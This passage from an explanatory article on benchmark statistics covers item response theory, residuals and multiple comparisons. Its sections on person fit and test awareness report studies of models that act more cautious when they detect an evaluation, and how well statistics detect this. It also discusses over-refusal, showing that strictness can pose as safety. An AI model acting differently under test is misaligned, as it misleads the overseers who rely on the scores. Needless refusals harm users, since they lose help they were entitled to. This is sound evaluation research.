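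Averaging such tests can rank the wrong model higher. A model that refused every request would score 100%, 100% and 0% on these three benchmarks, and its average of 67% would beat a model that made the right choice 65% of the time on each. If an analyst reverses the over-refusal score before averaging, a higher score means a stricter model on all three tests, and their average correlation rises from −0.18 to 0.78. The combined score then consistently measures strictness, not safety, because the model that refuses everything would get 100%.

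### Answer patterns that do not fit

Once analysts have estimated a model's ability, they can check whether its individual answers fit the estimate. Psychologists call this person fit. Suppose a model should have a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. The probability that it passes both easy items and fails both hard ones is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The probability of the reverse is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Both patterns give a score of two out of four, but the second deserves a closer look. In a school exam, it might be a sign of copying or carelessness.

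A common person-fit statistic compares the log-probability of the actual answers with what the equation leads one to expect:

person fit = (log-probability of the answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

A strongly negative value means that the answers are an unlikely combination for any single level of ability.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether this method could reveal a model that behaves unusually well during a test. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, and in others it applied only to the model's weakest category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models.

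| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by person fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

A model that becomes more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a stricter policy, so its answers remain consistent with each other. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate detected 84% of these cases, but this comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflected the model's normal behaviour. The evidence comes from about 30 runs of each kind, and all the models followed simple instructions. A model that had learned to vary its behaviour more subtly might be harder to detect.

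Poor fit has several possible causes. Leaked items, or safety training aimed at one type of harm, could produce the same pattern as deliberate deception. So could a benchmark that measures several abilities, since a model might be strong in one and weak in another.

### Does HarmBench measure one ability?

Stewart and colleagues examined this possibility using 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items from the HELM Safety leaderboard. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 embed the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. HELM Safety has three other sets of harmful requests, but models passed 92% to 94% of those items, which leaves too few failures for this kind of analysis.

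A fifth of the answers were hidden, and the equation was used to predict them from the rest. Error was measured by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the equation gave to the model's actual answer. Computing e^−(log-loss) converts this average back into a typical probability for the actual answer.

| Equation | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
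| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, with a guessing parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the evidence for several abilities. The Rasch equation is a simpler version of the two-parameter one, yet it predicts much better, so the poor result in the first row probably has more to do with estimating 398 discriminations from only 81 models than with a missing ability. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer, and three abilities still predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

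Copyright requests account for much of the difference. Ability on them correlated at 0.45 with ability on direct requests and at 0.60 with ability on contextual requests, while direct and contextual abilities correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text, and less on its tendency to refuse. When they removed the copyright items, fitting one ability gave a log-loss of 0.293 and fitting two gave 0.278. The typical probability assigned to the actual result rose only from about 75% to 76%, although two abilities again did better every time.

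They also looked for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Thirteen items were unexpectedly easy for one developer's models when they matched models on a single refusal ability, but only one such item remained when they matched on a separate ability for each type of request. One explanation is that the single score mixed different behaviours and so matched models that were not alike. But finer matching can hide real differences between developers, because if one developer's models had an advantage on every contextual request, it would count as higher contextual ability.

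These results are in tension with *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which gives each model one HarmBench ability. It assumed a single ability within each benchmark and looked for more only across all eight benchmarks together. It also seems to have used a different set of HarmBench items. Its version had 296, of which 196 were direct requests, so the rest could include only one of the other two groups. The missing group was probably the copyright items. If so, the two sets of results conflict much less, because one ability predicts the items outside that group almost as well as two.

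*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* also fitted a single ability score per model to HarmBench, and the resulting model rankings closely matched those from the plain scores. The ability score therefore summarises the total well, but the total could still mix several behaviours. One number seems adequate for roughly ranking models on direct and contextual requests, though a publisher worried about copyright would need the separate copyright score.

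### Awareness of being tested

A safety score is useful only if models behave in tests roughly as they do in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, researchers from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Each model read 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The result is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

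The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling evaluations from real transcripts, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors. They may have done this partly by recognising the type of task. Agent sessions made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations, so a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60, still well below the lowest actual score. Differences in which model wrote the real transcripts also accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

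Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of some runs. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. This awareness also appears to affect behaviour. In several experiments, researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness.

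In a simple case, the effect on a score would be

test score = normal score + share of tests recognised × change in behaviour when recognised

Suppose two models both behave safely 80% of the time in ordinary use and 95% when they recognise a test. If one recognises 60% of the tests and the other 20%, they score 89% and 83%. The 6-point gap comes from how often they recognise tests, since they are equally safe in ordinary use. Recognising a test could also lower a model's score, since the model might take more risks if it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

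In a factor analysis, awareness of being tested could easily be mistaken for something else. If it made models more cautious on many tests, it would look like refusal strictness. Newer models are better at recognising tests, so awareness could also create a correlation between safety and capability. Subtracting capability would then remove part of the inflation in safety scores by accident. Person fit would probably miss a model that recognised the whole benchmark, because it missed most models that became cautious on every item. A better measure would be a second score for the same model with awareness suppressed, but outsiders usually lack the necessary access to the model's internals.

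### Why a larger residual is not always better

Li and colleagues measured the ability to recognise a test, not the inclination to act on that recognition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues' results suggest why this distinction matters. Scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, rose with capability, but more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and of harmful behaviour in text-based games.

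More of a capability normally helps, or at least does no harm, but too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, so only models with a moderate attitude to risk choose well.

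They describe this with two S-shaped curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A × σ[a × (θ − lower limit)] × σ[a × (upper limit − θ)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the strength of the propensity and a sets how steep the curves are. A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band, and the chance falls to about 50% at either limit. Without an upper limit, the equation becomes the ordinary two-parameter equation for capabilities.

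To test the equation, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted models from six families towards either extreme of four propensities, including attitude to risk and readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either alone, which supports treating the two separately. However, GPT-4.1 supplied the limits for each item, and prompted tendencies may be stronger or simpler than a model's own.

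The same reasoning applies to refusal, although it was not one of the four propensities. In the invented example below, a model's strictness θ affects how it responds to two kinds of request, with logit(refusing a harmful one) = 2 × (θ + 1) and logit(answering a harmless one) = 2 × (1 − θ).

| Strictness | Refuses a harmful request | Answers a harmless one | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 98% | 49% |
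| 0 | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 12% | 12% |

The strictest model would come first on a refusal test, although it is the least likely to handle both requests correctly. If all four models were equally capable, subtracting capability would not change this order.

Models also differ in how well they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that was better at this could refuse 98% of the harmful requests and answer 98% of the harmless ones at a strictness of 0. Unlike strictness, this is a skill that may well improve with general capability, so an analyst who subtracted capability from a safety score could remove the skill and leave mostly strictness.

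A positive residual on a refusal test means that a model refuses more than its capability predicts. Whether that is good depends on where the model is used. A company that runs a homework helper for children might accept many mistaken refusals, but a hospital whose doctors ask about lethal doses could not.

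## When is an unexplained score difference evidence of skill?

A model that beats its predicted score may have a special skill, but luck, a poor prediction or an unmeasured factor could produce the same residual. Skill becomes a more likely explanation if the residual is larger than the error in estimating it, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. The residual should also recur on fresh items and on another test of the same skill, and help predict how well the model does real work. Researchers who study investment funds use the bootstrap and persistence tests for similar purposes.

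### Four points on 500 tasks

In the earlier example, model D solved 80% of 500 coding tasks, 4 points more than its scores on other benchmarks predicted. If the tasks are independent random draws from a large stock of similar ones, D's score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If the prediction is exact, the residual is then about 2.2 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2.5% of the time. Most researchers would call that statistically significant if they had planned this one comparison in advance.

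But an analyst with a table of 50 models can look at 50 coding residuals. If no model has a true advantage or disadvantage and the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one gap this large = 1 − (1 − 0.025)⁵⁰ = 72%

If the 50 residuals were due only to chance, the largest would average about 2.25 standard errors, or +4 points. Chance alone could therefore explain D's residual.

In practice, models usually take the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so their luck is not independent. False alarms therefore come in clusters, which makes the chance of at least one lower than 72%, although the expected number is still about 1.3.

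The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a residual would have to reach 3.3 standard errors, or 5.9 points, to be significant. The correction works whether or not the comparisons are independent, but it misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false findings among the reported ones. The analyst sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × its position / n, and reports that comparison and all those before it as findings.

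Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave most differences significant. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on an accounting benchmark, which gives 36 pairs, and 34 of the differences remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The two exceptions were gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points between models adjacent in the ranking. All 36 differences were between actual scores, so they contained no prediction error.

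The comparisons were precise partly because they matched the models task by task. If two models each score 80% on 500 tasks and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the models were tested on separate tasks, it would be 2.5 points. Calculating the smaller error requires the individual answers, which developers often don't publish. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, had to use a less precise test on nine published MMLU scores.

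### The winner's curse

Choosing the model with the highest score also favours lucky models, which economists call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark had 173 entries, each a model combined with agent software, and two tied for first place at 79.2%.

Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and identified the top-scoring entry in each draw. They compared that entry's score on the draw with its score on all 500 tasks, averaged the differences and rescaled the result for the smaller sample. By this estimate, luck had raised the leaders' scores by 0.9 points. The data could not clearly separate the top 13 entries. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

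The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. OpenAI found leaked answers on this benchmark, and any points the leaders gained from them would remain in the corrected score.

The same selection effect applies to residuals. An analyst who picks D because it has the largest coding residual should expect that residual to shrink on new tasks.

### Error in the predicted score

The calculations for D treated the predicted 76% as exact, but it is an estimate. If its error is independent of the luck in D's coding score, then

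standard error of residual = √[(standard error of score)² + (standard error of prediction)²]

Suppose the prediction has a standard error of 3 points. The residual's standard error is then √(1.8² + 3²), or 3.5 points, so a residual of +4 points is only 1.1 standard errors from zero and would be unremarkable even as a single planned comparison. Adding coding tasks would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the 3 points of prediction error, and the residual would still be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

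The best estimate of D's true advantage is also less than 4 points. If models' true coding ability varies around what their other scores predict with a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate is 4 × 3² / (3² + 3.5²), or about 1.7 points.

The 3 points are an assumption, because the median error of 4.6 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found includes more than mistakes in the prediction itself. An analyst can isolate the prediction error by redrawing the models and items at random, estimating the factors again each time, and measuring how much the predicted score varies. This would still miss errors from leaving out a factor.

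Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict scores from those of similar models. It did well when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, but that advantage depended on memorized information about them. Such a prediction is unsuitable for calculating residuals, because if the predictor has memorized the score itself, a model's real advantage will disappear from the residual.

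### Where differences between models come from

A residual that is too large to be luck can still reflect something other than the skill in the benchmark's name. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, divided the variation in scores among its possible sources, using more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to study how far a score depends on the particular conditions of a test:

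score = mean + benchmark + contributor + architecture + deployment + interactions + remainder

The contributor is mainly the account that uploaded the model. Deployment covers choices such as tuning for chat. An interaction is the effect of a particular combination of factors, such as one architecture doing unusually well on one benchmark.

| Source | Share of variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43.1% |
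| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Interactions without the benchmark | 12.5% |
| Interactions with the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

Benchmark difficulty is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect rankings. Among the other single sources of score variation, the contributor mattered more than architecture and deployment combined. The contributor label also reflects differences in training data, methods and record-keeping, so Hardy and colleagues do not claim that contributors cause the variation in scores.

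Generalizability theory also estimates how reliably a ranking would carry over to other benchmarks of the same kind:

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + benchmark-dependent variance / number of benchmarks)

The stable variance is the 27.2% that comes from contributor, architecture, deployment and their interactions. The benchmark-dependent variance is the 29.8% in the last two rows. These shares give a reliability of 0.48 for a ranking on one benchmark and 0.85 for one on the average of six. Both values may be too low, since the remainder could include lasting differences between models with the same labels.

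For an overall ranking, this formula treats any dependence on the benchmark as error. If D really is unusually good at coding, the formula counts that strength as error too. The leaderboard has only one score per model and benchmark, so the remainder mixes such strengths with luck. Separating them requires a second set of items that test the same skill.

Hardy and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed pattern of loadings reproduces the correlations, instead of searching for whatever pattern fits the data. Of six patterns, they preferred one in which each item loads on a general factor and on a separate factor for its benchmark. But when they assigned items to benchmarks at random, a fit index fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit. The benchmark names therefore describe only part of what remains after removing general ability.

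Some of that remainder still depends on model size. Larger models had higher general ability and also scored higher on the factor specific to the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. A large model's positive residual on that test may just reflect the usual effect of size.

The effect of size on ordinary scores also varied between settings. Hardy and colleagues measured its stability as

slope reliability = (average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slopes]

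This was only 0.53 for ordinary scores, so subtracting one average effect of size from every score would give many models misleading residuals. A related index was 0.97 for the general factor.

The choice of factors matters most near the top of the ranking. The original ranking and the general-factor ranking correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the original top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute the change to noise from the leaderboard's environment. Some of the displaced models might instead have had real strengths on particular benchmarks, which a general factor leaves out.

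### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

Predictions can also be wrong in the same direction for a whole generation of models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways to estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, with complete results for at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they fitted the methods on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they fitted them on the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

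| Method | Predicting similar models | Predicting stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Prediction corrected by the new model's own answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was much better than a plain average for similar models but much worse for stronger ones. With 200 items instead of 50, its error on stronger models only fell to 11.1 points. The method in the last row predicts the new model's answer to every item, then corrects for how wrong those predictions were on the items the model took. It beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but usually by a small margin.

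This experiment was a harder test than most real releases, because the methods had no data on models between the weaker half and the top 30%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's typical error on newly released models was only 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also predicted a benchmark from its own items rather than from other benchmarks. Still, both kinds of prediction depend on relations between scores staying the same as models improve.

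This assumption can make general progress look like skill. Suppose that among older models, each extra point on knowledge tests goes with one extra point in coding. Every developer then adopts a training method that adds 5 points in knowledge and 15 in coding. The old relation predicts a coding gain of 5 points, so every model trained with the new method has a residual of +10. An analyst who examines one of these models might credit its developer with skill, although all its competitors made the same gain.

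Re-estimating the relation from models of the same period would remove the +10. Removing it is appropriate for a buyer choosing among current models, but not for someone asking whether AI has improved at coding since last year. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' positions on the dominant factor (R² of 0.505). Comparing only recent models reduces the effect of release date, but it leaves fewer models to estimate the factors from.

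### Does the advantage recur?

The easiest way to get fresh items is to split the benchmark in two. Xu and colleagues did this with their 14 benchmarks, using half the tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The winner's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points. Their correction, calculated from the first half alone, reduced this error to 0.7 points.

An analyst could check D's residual in the same way. If the residual came from luck in the choice of tasks, it should average zero on the other half. But both halves have the same format and possibly the same leaks, and the prediction for both relies on the same other benchmarks. If 76% was too low a prediction, the residual will recur for that reason alone. A more convincing check would use newly written tasks in another format and a prediction based on different benchmarks.

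Choosing another test of the same skill is hard. Desai and colleagues compared two ways of predicting models' answers on a pair of benchmarks. One used a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one by 0.016 on average for two reasoning tests, and by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. By this measure, two tests called "reasoning" had no more in common than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

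High scores on two reasoning tests could both come from general ability. The relevant measure is the partial correlation between the scores, controlling for general ability. Desai and colleagues leave calculating it to future work.

There is some evidence that residuals contain more than luck. *One Capability or Many?* analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. It predicted each of these four from the other 11, estimating the factors without the models whose scores it was predicting. An average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%, so the gain was about a sixth of what the average had left unexplained. Three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The predictors also included the other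 three work-related benchmarks, so the gain may come from what the work-related tests share.

### Do residuals predict useful results?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) is the closest available test. It evaluates 23 open models on four well-known commonsense tests and eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, following characters' false beliefs, and judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. If the commonsense tests measure a distinct skill, models that do better on them than their general ability predicts should also do better on the related tasks.

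Gevers and Daelemans removed the effects of model size, model family and three unrelated benchmarks from both sets of scores, then correlated the residuals. None of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence against a distinct skill, because with only 23 models and about nine control variables, a correlation would need to reach roughly 0.53 to pass the 5% threshold even without the correction. Several of the tasks also had fewer than 100 items.

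A prediction test gave more positive results for some tasks. The researchers fitted an equation on five model families and used it to predict scores for the sixth. On the false-belief task, an equation using model size and the unrelated benchmarks predicted scores worse than guessing the average (R² of about −0.28). Adding the commonsense scores raised R² to 0.48. For the physical-events task, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. But no version predicted sarcasm recognition better than guessing the average. The commonsense tests therefore seem to add some information, but it helps predict scores on only a few tasks.

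The study also compared the four commonsense tests with revised versions that fixed some of their known faults. Most of the revisions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals, but none reliably predicted scores on the other tasks better. Agreement between versions is weak evidence of a special skill, because general ability alone could keep the order the same.

All eight tasks were themselves short academic tests. No published study seems to have tested whether a model's residual on a benchmark predicts its performance in real work. There is little evidence that even ordinary scores do. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that benchmark makers rarely check scores against the results people want from using AI. In a user survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically clear difference in satisfaction among the three leading consumer chat platforms, despite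 frequent changes in their benchmark rankings. But satisfaction also depends on price and interface, so the survey is weak evidence of whether benchmark scores predict the quality of a model's work.

To test directly whether coding residuals reflect a useful skill, a company could calculate them for 30 models, give every model the same sample of the company's own programming work, and have reviewers mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the residuals do reflect a useful skill, adding them to the models' general scores should improve predictions of the reviewers' marks.

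### A reporting procedure

An evaluator who wants to claim that a model has a special skill could proceed as follows.

1. State the claim and whom the model is compared with, such as "D is better at coding than current models with similar scores elsewhere". List the factors that are foreign to this claim.
2. Before looking at the residuals, choose the models, benchmarks, scale and number of factors, and write down how many comparisons the analysis will make.
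3. Predict the score without the judged benchmark. For a claim about coding in general, leave out every coding test. Use models from the same period, and check whether the new model lies outside their range of ability.
4. Calculate an interval that includes luck in the choice of tasks, variation between repeated runs, and error in the prediction. Correct it for all the comparisons made, including those that the report leaves out.
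5. Repeat the test with fresh items and then in another format. If leaks or shortcuts are likely, change the condition that would allow them and measure the score again.
6. Compare the residual with marks for real work, if the claim is about usefulness.
7. Publish the actual score, the predicted score, the residual and its interval, together with the individual answers and a list of factors that the analysis did not measure.

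With the assumed prediction error of 3 points, the entry for D would read: "D scored 80% against a predicted 76%, a residual of +4 points (95% interval −3 to +11, before correction for 50 comparisons). The result has not been repeated on fresh tasks, and format familiarity and leaked answers were not measured." The evaluator could not claim a special coding skill on this evidence, but could not rule one out either, because the interval is wide.
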